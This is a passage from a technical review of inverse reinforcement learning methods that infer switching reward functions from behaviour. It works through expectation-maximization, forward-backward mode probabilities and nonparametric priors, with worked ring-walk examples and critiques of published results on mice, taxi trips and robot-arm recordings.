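P(z′ | z, s) = Σ_φ p(φ | s) P(z′ | z, φ)

Nguyen and colleagues allow for this in a parenthesis that makes an exception for an agent that knows how the features are distributed. If their simulated agent, which turns back at a barrier with probability 0.269, knew only that one cell in ten has a barrier, it would still expect to switch with probability 0.027 per step. That is enough to make Y the better choice in the example with X and Y. The reply is therefore convincing for a visitor on unfamiliar roads, but much less so for a taxi driver who has worked in the same city for years.

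In the later models, Zhu's and Ke's, no unseen features prevent the agent from planning for a switch, because it already knows everything the switching probabilities depend on. A mouse that has gone home after every drink could learn the pattern. Zhu and Sheng simply build the agent's unawareness into their first assumption, that each step follows the policy optimal for one of the reward functions.

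It is convenient to assume that the agent does not know its objective will change. Sheng and colleagues prove that, when the modes share no reward parameters, the reward part of each fitting step splits exactly into a separate problem for each mode. An aware agent's policy in one mode would depend on the rewards in all the others, so the problems would no longer separate. The size of the planning problem is a smaller obstacle to modelling an aware agent, since the 127-node labyrinth with three modes has only 381 pairs of state and mode. Planning would be much harder under Sheng's switching law, because the agent's state would have to include the recurrent network's internal summary, which consists of 128 numbers.

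### Economists' agents look ahead

In economists' dynamic discrete choice models, the agent normally plans over its whole state, including any part the researcher can't see. Arcidiacono and Miller (2011), in *Conditional Choice Probability Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models With Unobserved Heterogeneity*, allow this hidden part to stay fixed or to follow a Markov chain. The first case corresponds to sorting whole trajectories by reward function, and the second to switching within a trajectory. Kang's proof that dynamic discrete choice and softmax inverse reinforcement learning are the same model also applies here if the hidden part is treated as the mode. The economists' agent then solves the aware Bellman equation.

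An earlier version of the work, Arcidiacono and Miller (2007), *CCP Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Heterogeneity*, gives the example of firms that decide in each period whether to enter a market or stay in it. Demand is either high or low, follows a Markov chain, and affects profits. The firms know the level of demand, but the researcher doesn't. Each firm values the next period by averaging over the next level of demand, just as the aware equation averages over the next mode. The hidden variable describes the market rather than what the firm wants, but it alters the reward function in the same way as a change of objective.

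*Hidden Rust Models* (Connault, 2014) has an example closer to a changing objective. Teachers in rural India choose each day whether to work, and their monthly wage depends on how many days they worked. The hidden variable is a teacher's willingness to work, which follows a Markov chain and may reflect illness or a need to travel. A teacher who expects to be less willing next week has a reason to work extra days now. An observer who assumed that the teacher did not anticipate such changes would mistake the extra days for greater willingness to work.

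These models are also practical to fit. Connault solves one planning problem over the full state and then sums out the hidden variable with a recursion like the one for α. Finding the maximum-likelihood estimate took about three seconds on an ordinary desktop computer.

Arcidiacono and Miller avoid solving the full planning problem by calculating future values from choice probabilities. The softmax rule π = exp(Q − V) implies that V = Q − ln π for any action. If one action, such as leaving the market, ends the problem with a known payoff, the value of a state is that payoff minus the log-probability of leaving. Suppose leaving pays nothing, and a firm leaves with probability 0.05 when demand is high and 0.4 when it is low. The two states are then worth 3.00 and 0.92. If high demand turns low with probability 0.2, a firm that knows this and currently has high demand values the next period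 at 0.8 × 3.00 + 0.2 × 0.92, or 2.58. A firm that assumes demand will stay high would use 3.00. Since the researcher doesn't observe demand, the method has to alternate between estimating the leaving probabilities and estimating the hidden states.

The economists' assumption has its own weakness, because it usually implies that the agent knows the true switching law. A person may know that they will get tired but badly misjudge how soon. Such a person is only partly aware of the change, and an observer who assumes correct foresight will also infer distorted rewards.

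## How are the reward functions and the switch points estimated together?

The observer knows neither the reward functions nor the mode at each step, but knowing one would help estimate the other. Given the modes, the observer could group the steps by mode and run ordinary inverse reinforcement learning on each group, and given the reward functions, the observer could use the policies they imply to infer where the switches probably lie. Nguyen, Zhu, Ke and Sheng all use expectation-maximization, an algorithm that starts from a guess and alternates between two steps. The expectation step computes the mode probabilities from the current reward functions and switching law. The maximization step then re-estimates the reward functions and switching law while holding those probabilities fixed.

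Babeş-Vroman and colleagues sorted whole trajectories in the same way, but here every step of a trajectory has its own mode probabilities.

### Mode probabilities from both directions

The recursion for αₜ(z), the probability of everything recorded up to step t together with mode z, runs forward through the trajectory. A second recursion runs backward. Let βₜ(z) be the probability of everything recorded after step t, given mode z and the recorded state and action at step t. It equals 1 at the last step, and before that

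βₜ(z) = Σ_z′ P(z′ | z, sₜ) P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) π(aₜ₊₁ | sₜ₊₁, z′) βₜ₊₁(z′)

Multiplying the two gives the mode probability:

P(zₜ = z | data) = αₜ(z) βₜ(z) / P(data)

The denominator is the sum of αₜ(z) βₜ(z) over the modes, which is the same at every step. The switching law also needs the probability of each pair of neighbouring modes:

P(zₜ₋₁ = i, zₜ = j | data) = αₜ₋₁(i) P(j | i, sₜ₋₁) P(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁) π(aₜ | sₜ, j) βₜ(j) / P(data)

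As before, the dynamics cancel out. (Anyone implementing this from the appendices of Zhu or Ke should take care, because each has a time index out of place, Zhu's in the pair formula and Ke's in the backward recursion.)

### Five moves on the ring

Suppose the walker on the ring makes three clockwise moves and then two anticlockwise ones. The observer starts with the correct policies and switching law, and gives each mode a starting probability of 0.5.

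If the walker was in mode C at the third step, its anticlockwise fourth move has two possible explanations. It could be a slip with the mode unchanged, which has probability 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, or the mode could have switched to A, which has probability 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. At this point a slip is the better explanation. After a second anticlockwise move at the fifth step, a switch is the better explanation, because two slips in a row have probability 0.18 × 0.18 = 0.0324, whereas a switch followed by a second step in mode A has probability 0.08 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.0576.

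The full calculation also allows for switches at other steps:

| Step | Move | α(C) | α(A) | β(C) | β(A) | Probability of mode C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clockwise | 0.4000 | 0.1000 | 0.0648 | 0.0259 | 0.909 |
| 2 | Clockwise | 0.2960 | 0.0260 | 0.0871 | 0.1053 | 0.904 |
| 3 | Clockwise | 0.2152 | 0.0106 | 0.1060 | 0.5380 | 0.800 |
| 4 | Anticlockwise | 0.0389 | 0.0248 | 0.2600 | 0.7400 | 0.355 |
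| 5 | Anticlockwise | 0.0075 | 0.0210 | 1 | 1 | 0.263 |

In every row, α(C)β(C) + α(A)β(A) comes to 0.0285, the probability of the five moves. Using only the first four moves, the observer would give mode C a probability of 0.0389 / (0.0389 + 0.0248), or 0.61, at the fourth step. The backward pass adds the evidence from the fifth move, which lowers this probability to 0.355.

### Why the objective splits

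The likelihood is hard to maximize directly because it is a sum over mode sequences, and the logarithm of a sum doesn't break into separate parts. The logarithm of the probability of a single mode sequence does, because that probability is a product. Expectation-maximization therefore averages these logarithms over the mode sequences, weighting each sequence by its probability under the current parameters. The result is

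G = Σ_z P(z₁ = z | data) ln p(z)
 + Σₜ Σᵢⱼ P(zₜ₋₁ = i, zₜ = j | data) ln P(j | i, sₜ₋₁)
 + Σₜ Σ_z P(zₜ = z | data) ln π(aₜ | sₜ, z)
 + terms for the starting state and the dynamics

The probabilities in front of the logarithms are fixed numbers from the expectation step. The first line contains only the starting probabilities, the second only the switching law, and the third only the reward functions, so each line can be maximized separately. Zhu and colleagues prove that the third line splits again into one problem per mode if the agent doesn't anticipate switches.

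Any increase in G raises the log-likelihood by at least as much. The ratio of the new likelihood to the old one equals an average, over mode sequences, of the ratio of each sequence's new joint probability to its old one. The logarithm of this average is the increase in log-likelihood, and it is at least the average of the logarithms, which is the increase in G.

### The updates

For a plain Markov chain, the new probability of going from mode i to mode j is the expected number of changes from i to j divided by the expected number of steps in mode i, excluding the last step. In the ring example, the observer expects 0.697 changes from C to A and 2.968 steps in mode C, so the estimated probability of leaving C rises from 0.1 to 0.235, while the probability of leaving A falls to 0.050. The same fractions, computed separately for each visited state, give a table of state-dependent probabilities.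 The linear model based on observed features has no such formula, and Nguyen and colleagues fit its weights by gradient ascent.

The reward update is ordinary inverse reinforcement learning with weighted data. In mode C, the three clockwise moves have a total weight of 0.909 + 0.904 + 0.800 = 2.613, and the two anticlockwise moves have a total weight of 0.355 + 0.263 = 0.618. If the reward depends only on direction, the difference between the two rewards rises from ln 4 = 1.386 to ln(2.613 / 0.618) = 1.441. In mode A, the difference becomes 1.273 in favour of anticlockwise moves.

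With all these updates, and a starting probability of 0.909 for mode C, the probability of the five moves rises from 0.0285 to 0.0708. This does not mean the estimates have improved, since the observer started from the true policies and switching law. Five moves are too few to estimate five free parameters. For example, a walker that always goes clockwise in mode C, leaves it with probability 1/3, and then goes anticlockwise forever would fit even better, with a probability of 4/27, or 0.148, but its rewards would have to be infinitely large.

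Sheng and colleagues use the weights themselves, while Zhu and colleagues replace them with random draws. Zhu and colleagues include each step in a mode's data with a probability equal to the step's probability of belonging to that mode. The draws for different modes are independent, so the fourth step on the ring would land in both modes' data 23% of the time and in neither another 23% of the time. The randomness averages out over a long recording, but a single round can lower the likelihood.

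### The likeliest segmentation

Mode probabilities describe one step at a time. To divide a trajectory into segments, Nguyen and colleagues run the Viterbi algorithm once the parameters are final. It is the forward recursion with the sum replaced by a maximum:

vₜ(z) = P(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁) π(aₜ | sₜ, z) max_z′ [vₜ₋₁(z′) P(z | z′, sₜ₋₁)]

Here vₜ(z) is the probability of the best mode sequence that ends in mode z at step t. (In Nguyen's model the switching law uses sₜ where this formula has sₜ₋₁.) The algorithm records which earlier mode gave each maximum. At the end it takes the mode with the largest v and follows the records back to the start.

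With the original parameters on the ring, the most likely sequence after four moves is mode C throughout, at 0.0373, against 0.0166 for the most likely sequence that ends in A. After five moves, the most likely sequence has three steps in C and then two in A, at 0.0119, and C throughout is second at 0.0067. Dividing by the total over all sequences, 0.0285, gives the first a probability of only 42% and the second, which has no switch, 24%. A switch one step earlier and a switch one step later each have a probability of about 10%. A drawing of the most likely segmentation shows a single boundary without this uncertainty, so it is best read alongside the mode probabilities.

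### What the chain costs

The backward pass takes as many multiplications as the forward pass, about nK² for n steps and K modes. PRISM, the method of Sheng and colleagues, takes only about nK because it treats the modes at different steps as independent. With 500 steps and three modes, that is roughly 1,500 multiplications instead of 4,500.

The saving matters little at this size. In the mouse labyrinth, one round of PRISM took 1.92 seconds on a laptop graphics processor, of which the three reward updates took 1.80 seconds and computing the mode probabilities took 0.03 seconds. The whole fit needed about 140 rounds, or five minutes. On robot recordings, computing the mode probabilities took a larger share of the time, 4.10 of 8.54 seconds.

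PRISM also omits the backward pass. If its recurrent network, using only earlier moves, exactly matched the true chain's predictions on the ring, it would give mode C a probability of 0.61 at the fourth step and would not revise that figure after the fifth move.

Giving the network the current action, as in the grid and labyrinth experiments, also creates a feedback loop during fitting. The expectation step multiplies the network's weight for each mode by the policy's probability of the action, and the maximization step trains the network to reproduce the result. Suppose the network starts with even weights on the ring, the policies stay fixed, and the network learns to match its target exactly in each round. Over three rounds, the odds it gives mode C after a clockwise move rise from 1 to 4, 16 and 64. It then assigns mode C a probability of 98.5% for every clockwise move, regardless of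 the neighbouring moves, so the modes only indicate the direction of each move. Only the labyrinth fit had penalties on rapid changes to work against this.

### Three ways to solve for the rewards

The reward update has to find rewards whose softmax policy fits the weighted actions. The methods differ in how they compute the value of the next state and how they search for the rewards.

| Method | Value of the next state | Search |
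|---|---|---|
| Nguyen | Average Q-value, weighted by the policy | Gradient ascent on feature weights |
| Zhu, Sheng | Largest Q-value | Linear equations in each state |
| Ke | Logarithm of the sum of exponentials | Gradients through 100 rounds of soft Q iteration |

Nguyen and colleagues write the reward as a weighted sum of state features and fit the weights by gradient ascent. For each set of weights, they compute the Q-values by value iteration, which means starting with a guess and applying the Bellman equation repeatedly until the values stop changing. They then differentiate the policy with respect to the weights and use the gradient to update them.

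When Q-values change, the weighted average in their Bellman equation can change by more than any of them, so repeated substitution may not bring two different guesses closer together. *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi and Littman, 2016) gives a decision problem with two states and a discount factor of 0.98 in which the equation has two solutions, so a reward function may not determine a single policy. Replacing the average with the largest Q-value or the logarithm of the sum of exponentials avoids the problem. The example depends on particular settings, and nothing suggests that the problem occurred in Nguyen's experiments.

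**Inverse action-value iteration.** Zhu and Sheng use a closed-form solver that Kalweit and colleagues introduced in 2020. It begins by estimating the policy directly, as the weighted frequency π̂(a | s) of each action in each state. Under a softmax policy, these frequencies fix the differences between Q-values:

Q(s, a) − Q(s, b) = ln π̂(a | s) − ln π̂(b | s)

The Bellman equation turns Q-values into rewards. Define

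μ(s, a) = ln π̂(a | s) − γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)

Then r(s, a) − μ(s, a) must be the same for every action in a state. Zhu and colleagues write this as one linear equation per action and solve them by least squares. The equations leave one constant per state undetermined, and the smallest solution is the one whose rewards sum to zero in each state. If the agent can never return to an earlier state, one backward sweep through the states is enough. Otherwise the solver has to sweep repeatedly, because μ depends on Q-values that are still changing.

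The reviews on NeurIPS's page for *Deep Inverse Q-learning with Constraints* (2020), the paper that introduced the solver, raise three problems. One reviewer asked whether the repeated sweeps are guaranteed to converge and was still asking for a formal statement after the reply. With the smallest solution they do converge, as substituting it into the Bellman equation shows. For m actions,

Q(s, a) = ln π̂(a | s) − (1/m) Σ_b ln π̂(b | s) + (γ/m) Σ_b Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, b) maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)

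Each sweep shrinks the remaining error by at least a factor of γ.

The same reviewer raises a second problem. If the agent never takes an action in some state, the action's estimated probability there is zero and its logarithm is minus infinity, so no finite reward fits. Rarely visited states will often have such actions, so any implementation needs to set a minimum probability or add a small count to each action.

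The third problem is an agent that plans with the soft Bellman equation, whereas this solver pairs a softmax policy with a hard maximum. The mismatch leaves a definite mark on the rewards. For a soft planner, the value of a state is higher than its largest Q-value by −ln maxₐ π(a | s). The solver has no such term in its Bellman equation and has to put it in the rewards:

r_hard(s, a) = r_soft(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) [−ln maxₐ′ π(a′ | s′)]

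These rewards explain the soft planner's behaviour perfectly, but they include a bonus for moving to states where the agent acts unpredictably. If the next state is a junction where the agent turns left and right equally often, the bonus is γ ln 2, or 0.67 with the discount factor of 0.97 that Sheng and colleagues used in the labyrinth.

Only the first term in the equation for Q depends on the action, so the softmax policy is always exactly π̂, the weighted action frequencies. The mode probabilities and the held-out log-likelihood therefore don't depend on the discount factor, the dynamics or the hard maximum. When the methods of Zhu and Sheng use this solver, their segmentation is that of a hidden Markov model with a free table of action probabilities for each mode, and the rewards are computed from that table. The methods' success at predicting behaviour is thus evidence for switching policies,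 but it doesn't test whether the agent plans as the Bellman equation assumes.

**Soft Q iteration.** Ke and colleagues use the soft Bellman equation from the start, so their agent accounts for its own future randomness when it plans. They apply the equation 100 times and use automatic differentiation through all 100 iterations to get the gradient of G with respect to the rewards. With their discount factor of 0.95, this reduces any initial error in the Q-values to at most 0.6% of its original size. The method is slower than solving linear equations, but it works when the rewards are restricted, for example to depend only on the last two states.

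### Nguyen's three tests

Nguyen and colleagues compared their switching algorithm with the version that sorts whole trajectories. The first test used a five-by-five grid of land, water and obstacles. Both of the simulated agent's reward functions gave 30 for the destination, but one added 20 for land and the other 20 for water. The agent could change its objective in only two cells, with probability 0.7 from land to water and 0.5 from water to land. Its moves succeeded 85% of the time. With up to 1,500 trajectories, the switching algorithm's log-likelihood came close to the true model's, while the sorting algorithm's stayed well below it. The switching algorithm estimated some switching probabilities poorly because few trajectories contained evidence about them, but for the same reason these errors hardly affected the log-likelihood.

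On the second grid, which has barriers, the switching algorithm again scored close to the true model. Its success at the withheld barrier cell depends on the simulated agent responding to all barriers in the same way, which the linear model also assumes.

The third test used the 59 Singapore taxi trips, which all had the same origin and destination. Six of each road segment's seven features showed which named road it belonged to, and the seventh was its distance from the destination. One estimated reward function had a weight of −49.0 on distance and 35.7 on Jalan Bukit Merah, the road on the shortest route. Nguyen and colleagues interpret this function as driving directly to the destination. The other had a weight of −9.2 on distance and its largest weight, 30.5, on Depot Road. They interpret this one as taking a detour. The sorting algorithm found two versions of the direct objective and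 no detour.

This is weaker evidence than the grids provide, partly because nobody knows the drivers' true objectives. The score is also the average log-likelihood over all 59 trips, including those used for fitting. When all 59 are used for fitting, none are held out, and a model that contains a simpler one as a special case can't score lower than it unless the search fails. The scores from fits to fewer trips are more informative, and the switching model scored higher on those too.

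The one segmentation that Nguyen and colleagues show also fits the labels poorly. The driver starts in the "detour" mode on a slip road, switches to the "direct" mode on turning into Alexandra Road, and then takes the detour along Depot Road while still in the "direct" mode. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the switch to speed, which was low on the uphill slip road and higher afterwards.

### Starting values

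Expectation-maximization improves the likelihood from its starting point and can stop at a poor solution. This is clearest when the two reward functions start out identical. On the ring, with a symmetric switching law, every mode probability is then 0.5. Both modes get the same weighted data, with three clockwise moves for every two anticlockwise, so both get a clockwise probability of 0.6, and the next round changes nothing. The five moves have a probability of 0.0346 under this solution, less than half their probability after one round from the better start.

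Random starting values break the tie, but different starts can lead to different solutions. Nguyen and colleagues ran the algorithm from 20 random starts and kept the run with the highest G. That may not be the run with the highest likelihood, because the log-likelihood equals G plus the entropy of the mode sequence, which measures how uncertain the segmentation is. Choosing by G therefore favours runs with confident segmentations.

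Zhu and colleagues ran the search from ten starting points, each with diagonal entries close to 0.95 in the switching matrix, so that the modes were persistent at the start. They kept the run with the best log-likelihood on the test data, which makes the reported score somewhat too favourable. A third portion of the data, used only to choose among runs, would avoid this. All of these searches take the number of modes as given.

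### Where the dynamics come from

All three reward solvers need the dynamics, which specify where each action leads. In the labyrinth, every action leads to a known neighbouring node. When the dynamics are unknown, they can be estimated from the recorded transitions before fitting, because they have their own term in G.

Such an estimate of the dynamics can be rough. For the robot recordings, Sheng and colleagues grouped camera images into 2,048 states and arm movements into 32 actions, giving 65,536 state-action pairs. On average, a trajectory visits about eight states (0.37%), a quarter of them only once. Because their solver reproduces the action frequencies whatever the dynamics are, errors in the estimated dynamics distort the robot's reward functions but not the division into phases such as grasping and carrying.

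Other solvers learn from the recorded transitions without building a model of the dynamics. Zhu and colleagues used inverse Q-learning, which replaces the average over next states with a running average over the transitions that occurred, for nine mice choosing between two water spouts. Ke and colleagues tried a different solver of this kind on their simulated home-and-water grid. The inferred rewards had a correlation of 0.737 with the true ones and were noisier than those from soft Q iteration, though the high-reward cells were still visible. Neither solver can learn where an action leads in a state where the agent never took it, because the recording contains no such transitions.

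## How many reward functions does the behaviour need?

Expectation-maximization requires the number of modes, K, in advance. Maximizing the log-likelihood on the training data can't determine K, because the best value never falls as K grows. Some researchers therefore put a prior on the ways of dividing a recording into groups and infer the number of groups from the data. Others fit models with several values of K and choose one themselves.

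### The seating rule

The usual prior is the Dirichlet process, which Choi and Kim used to sort whole trajectories. Statisticians explain it with a restaurant in which customers arrive one at a time and pick a table. If n customers already sit in the restaurant, nⱼ of them at table j, the next customer chooses as follows:

P(join table j) = nⱼ / (n + c)

P(open a new table) = c / (n + c)

The number of tables is unlimited. The analyst sets the concentration c instead of K, but c also affects the number of tables inferred. Under the prior, 500 customers occupy 6.8 tables on average if c = 1, and 23.6 if c = 5.

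*Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Michini and How, 2012) applies the rule to single steps. Each customer is one recorded state-action pair, and each table is a subgoal, a reward function that gives a fixed reward in one state and nothing anywhere else. The agent follows a softmax policy towards the subgoal.

A Gibbs sampler, which redraws one unknown at a time while holding the others fixed, then estimates the grouping. It moves each pair to a table with a probability proportional to the seating probability times the probability of the action under that table's subgoal. It also redraws each table's subgoal, favouring states that make all the actions at the table probable. (The printed formula for this second step adds the action probabilities where it should multiply them.)

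Simple subgoals reduce computation. Michini and How consider only states that the demonstrator visited as candidate subgoals, so they can solve one planning problem per candidate at the start and reuse the solutions. In their comparison, setup took 15.3 seconds and each round took 0.21 seconds, while three methods that assume a single reward function took 1.16 to 3.27 seconds per round.

They ran three tests on a 20 by 20 grid. In the first, the demonstrator headed for three cells in turn. After 100 rounds the sampler had located all three, although the assignment of steps that suited more than one subgoal was still uncertain. In the second, the demonstrator followed one ordinary reward function, and the subgoal method did about as well as the single-reward methods. In the third, the demonstrator walked a closed loop through four subgoals. The subgoal method found all four cells, while the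 single-reward methods never settled on a policy that fitted.

The score in these tests counts mismatches on the same state-action pairs used to fit the method. The demonstrator always chose the best action, so the tests don't show whether the method can distinguish a mistake from a change in reward function.

The number of subgoals also depends on how simple each reward function has to be. A walk around a loop that never crosses itself follows a fixed policy, so one reward function over state-action pairs can explain it. The same walk needs four reward functions if each may reward only one cell. The count of four comes from that restriction, so it doesn't show that the walker changed goals four times.

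### Why it switches too readily

The seating rule uses the number of customers at each table but not the order in which they arrived. If half of the earlier steps belong to one subgoal, the next step has about an even chance of belonging to it, regardless of which subgoal the previous step belonged to.

For example, suppose an observer knows both policies of the walker on the ring and sees two clockwise moves, one anticlockwise move, and two more clockwise moves. With the true Markov chain, mode C has a probability of 87% at the third step, so the anticlockwise move is probably a slip. With the seating rule and two equally large tables, the probability is only 20%, because the neighbouring moves don't affect it. If the observer uses the seating rule to label each step with its more probable mode, the label will change at 35.6% of steps in a long recording, although the true mode switches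 at only 10%.

Zhu and colleagues raise a related objection, that Dirichlet process mixtures often create redundant modes and switch rapidly among them. If two tables have nearly the same subgoal, moving steps between them hardly changes the probability of the actions, and the seating rule does not make neighbouring steps more likely to share a table.

### Adding persistence

Surana and Srivastava (2014), in *Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Switched Markov Decision Processes*, replace the mixture with a Markov chain that has no fixed number of modes. Their prior is the sticky hierarchical Dirichlet process. In its standard form, the probability of going from mode i to mode j, given the moves between modes so far, is

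P(j | i) = (nᵢⱼ + c wⱼ + κ [i = j]) / (nᵢ + c + κ)

Here nᵢⱼ counts the earlier moves from i to j, and nᵢ counts all earlier moves from i, including those that stayed in i. The weight wⱼ is mode j's share in a list common to all modes, with some share reserved for modes that haven't appeared yet. The model is called "hierarchical" because the modes share this list; without it, each mode would have its own separate set of successors. The bracket equals 1 if i and j are the same mode and 0 otherwise, so κ has the same effect as adding κ imaginary earlier moves in which the agent stayed in mode i.

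With c = 1 and wᵢ = 0.25, the probability of staying in mode i before any data is 0.25 if κ = 0 and 0.925 if κ = 9. The data can still outweigh the prior. After 100 real moves from mode i, 50 of which left it, the probability for κ = 9 falls to 0.54.

Surana and Srivastava tested the model in a simulated surveillance scenario and report that it could learn, predict and classify complex behaviour. The main drawback is the computation required, which Zhu and colleagues warn can make this kind of Bayesian inference intractable even for problems of moderate size.

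In 2015, Ranchod and colleagues extended the model to discover skills that several demonstrations can share, each with its own reward function. They added a beta process, a prior under which each demonstration uses its own subset of a common library of skills. One demonstration might use the first and third skills, and another the second and third. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Nonparametric Spatio-Temporal Subgoal Modeling* (Šošić, Rueckert and colleagues, 2018) describes the resulting model as highly flexible but computationally demanding, because every step of the sampler involves several rounds of inverse reinforcement learning.

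Šošić and colleagues return to Michini and How's easily computed subgoals but change the seating rule. Each step either sits alone or chooses another step to sit with, and the probability of choosing a given step falls with the time between the two. Steps linked by a chain of these choices share a subgoal. A lone odd move can still form its own group, but its neighbours are close enough in time to link across it. If the probability levels off above zero for steps far apart in time, the model also allows the agent to return to an old subgoal much later.

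This version has no switching probabilities to estimate, which Šošić and colleagues count as an advantage. Without a model of switching, though, it can divide a recording but can't estimate which objective tends to follow which.

A second version assigns subgoals to states instead of time steps. It measures the distance between two states by the expected number of steps from one to the other under the best policy for getting there. Since each state keeps its subgoal throughout, this version describes an agent with a fixed policy. Šošić and colleagues see only two theoretical reasons to prefer the time-based version: the agent's reward function really changes, or its decisions depend on something missing from the recorded state.

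On Michini and How's three-subgoal recording, both versions produced smoother divisions than the original method, and the time-based version found three successive phases. A larger test used 100 randomly generated decision problems, each with 100 states and ten actions, and a demonstrator that took the best action 90% of the time. The state-based version predicted good actions clearly better than Michini and How's method. But every demonstrator in that test had a single, fixed reward function, so the test measured generalisation to new states and did not assess whether the methods can detect switches.

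Šošić and colleagues also found that the softmax policy makes their method misplace subgoals. When an agent walks straight up a grid, the original method gives too much probability to subgoals in the corners and along the upper edge. An agent that aims for an edge cell keeps bouncing off the wall and hitting the cell again, which inflates the Q-values. They fix this by rescaling the Q-values in each state so that the worst action scores 0 and the best scores 1. The best action is then more likely than the worst by the same factor in every state. This removes most of the distortion, but it makes the modelled agent equally decisive where the choice hardly matters. A random move there counts as heavily against a subgoal as a serious mistake.

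### Segments first, rewards afterwards

All of these methods infer the segments and the reward functions together. *HIRL* (Krishnan, Garg and colleagues, 2016) instead finds the segments first, using only the motion. It slides a short window along each demonstration and groups the windows by the linear motion that best describes them, with a Dirichlet process prior on the number of groups. It places a boundary wherever the group changes. A second round of clustering keeps the boundaries that occur at similar places and times across demonstrations, and these become an ordered list of subgoal regions.

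The reward function then covers both the state and the agent's progress through the list:

R = θ · f(s, a) + u · v

The vector f holds ordinary features, and v holds one flag per region, which turns on when the agent reaches that region after all the earlier ones. With k regions, the flags have only k + 1 possible settings, so the problem stays small. An observer can work out v from the states visited so far, so the mode is no longer hidden.

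The formula also uses the same feature weights θ in every stage. The rewards in two stages differ only by a constant, and the agent behaves differently because each new region brings a new bonus. Here, one reward function defined on a larger state describes behaviour that other methods would divide among several.

In the main test, a simulated car had to park between two others. From five demonstrations, the method found two intermediate subgoals, one for positioning the car and one for turning it before reversing. A learner trained on the resulting rewards parked successfully 93% of the time after 1,250 practice episodes, compared with 60% for a learner trained on rewards from ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. When the car's speed was hidden from the learners, the first succeeded 86% of the time after 2,000 episodes and the second less than 10%. The gap is larger without speed because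 the right action then depends on the stage of the manoeuvre, which a learner can't tell from position and heading alone.

These figures measure how useful the rewards are for training, not whether the driver had three objectives. By contrast, in a maze with only one route, adding segments slowed learning by 60%. A change of motion is also an unreliable sign of a change of objective. A driver may turn a corner without changing destination, or change destination and drive straight on for a while. Krishnan and colleagues fix the boundaries before fitting any rewards, so the fitting can't correct a misplaced boundary.

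### Choosing the number by hand

Zhu and colleagues defend leaving K to the analyst because, they argue, it lets researchers set the level of abstraction according to their expertise and interests. One researcher may need only "looking for water" and "going home", while another may need to separate two ways of looking for water. On this view, K has no single true value because it depends on how much detail the researcher wants.

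They still consult the data, using the Bayesian information criterion:

BIC = p ln n − 2 ln L

Here p is the number of free parameters, n the number of observations and L the likelihood, and lower values of the criterion are better. On the ring, a model with two modes has five free parameters and one with three modes has eleven. In a recording of 1,000 steps, the third mode has to raise the total log-likelihood by more than 3 × ln 1,000, or 20.7, to be worth including.

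For the nine mice choosing between two water spouts, both two and three modes were reasonable by the criterion, and Zhu and colleagues chose three because they judged that it made more biological sense. In the third mode, which lasts only a few trials at a time, a mouse tends to switch spouts whether or not it has just received water.

Nguyen and colleagues used a more informal check on the Singapore taxi trips. When they fitted three reward functions, two came out similar, so they reported the fit with two. With only 59 trips, this is a sensible reason to stop there. But a duplicate reward function doesn't prove that a mode is unnecessary, because two modes can share an objective and differ in how long they last or what follows them. For example, the agent with the frustration counter has only two reward functions but needs 14 modes under an ordinary Markov chain.

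### Robot arms and the rising score

Sheng and colleagues faced the choice on BridgeData V2, a large set of recordings in which people steered a robot arm by remote control. Nobody had told the algorithm what the phases of a task were. They fitted PRISM with one to six modes and scored each fit on held-out recordings:

| Modes (K) | Held-out log-likelihood per step | Gain over one mode | ln K |
|---|---|---|---|
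| 1 | −2.52 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −1.81 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| 3 | −1.43 | 1.09 | 1.10 |
| 4 | −1.17 | 1.36 | 1.39 |
| 5 | −0.97 | 1.55 | 1.61 |
| 6 | −0.82 | 1.70 | 1.79 |

The score keeps rising without levelling off, so selecting by likelihood alone would give six modes or more. Sheng and colleagues nevertheless show the fit with four modes, which they call approach/depart, grasp, carry and idle. With five or more, the segments become very short, and the new modes capture brief gripper adjustments that are hard to interpret as separate objectives.

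The last column, which is not in their paper, suggests a reason for the steady rise. No model with K policies can beat the best single policy by more than ln K per step on average. To see this, take the highest probability that any of the K policies gives to each action in a state. These maxima add up to at most K, so dividing them by their sum gives a single policy that is at most ln K worse. The observed gains are close to this ceiling for every K. (At K = 2 the gain is slightly above it, which is possible because the fitted single policy is not exactly the best one.)

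A model that predicts each action from earlier steps could get so close only under extreme conditions. The past would have to reveal the mode almost perfectly, and the modes would have to be about equally common in each state and share almost no actions there. A network that receives the current action as input can do it easily, by sorting the 32 kinds of arm movement into K groups of similar frequency and calling each group a mode. The appendix by Sheng and colleagues lists the current action among the network's inputs and gives the same embedding size for the robot data as for the labyrinth. Their main text leaves some doubt, since it also says that the input in visual tasks may come from an image encoder. If the network did receive the current action, the rising score is mostly an artefact and can't be used to choose K.

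The names of the four modes fit this explanation well. "Grasp" means that the gripper is closing and "idle" means minor adjustments, which both describe movements more than aims. "Approach/depart" covers moving both towards the target and away from it, an odd combination for a single reward function. The segments are continuous over time, and their boundaries look consistent across different objects and settings. But groups of movements would also form continuous segments, because an arm's successive movements tend to be alike.

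Even a properly computed held-out score would measure how many modes help to predict actions, which may exceed the number of objectives. The states are coarse groups of camera images, so an extra mode can improve prediction by carrying detail that the grouping discarded, such as the gripper's exact position. It can also capture segment lengths that a simpler model gets wrong. If the score levels off, that is reasonable evidence that prediction doesn't need more modes, but if it keeps rising, the states may only be too coarse. Choosing the number of modes by whether the segments have obvious names avoids many tiny modes, but it favours divisions that people already expect.

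Sheng and colleagues conclude from their experiments that switching between discrete goals appears in "both biological and artificial agents". The robot recordings can't support the claim about artificial agents, because a person chose every movement of the arm, so any objectives in the data are the operator's. Testing that claim would require recordings of a robot acting on its own policy.

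## Do the objectives of real animals jump or drift?

Switching models let the objective change abruptly from one step to the next. But thirst and fatigue build up gradually, so an animal's rewards might drift instead. Researchers have compared the two assumptions mainly on recordings of mice in a maze. Switching models predicted the mice's behaviour better than a model with drift, but the models also differed in other ways that could explain much of the improvement.

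### A night in the labyrinth

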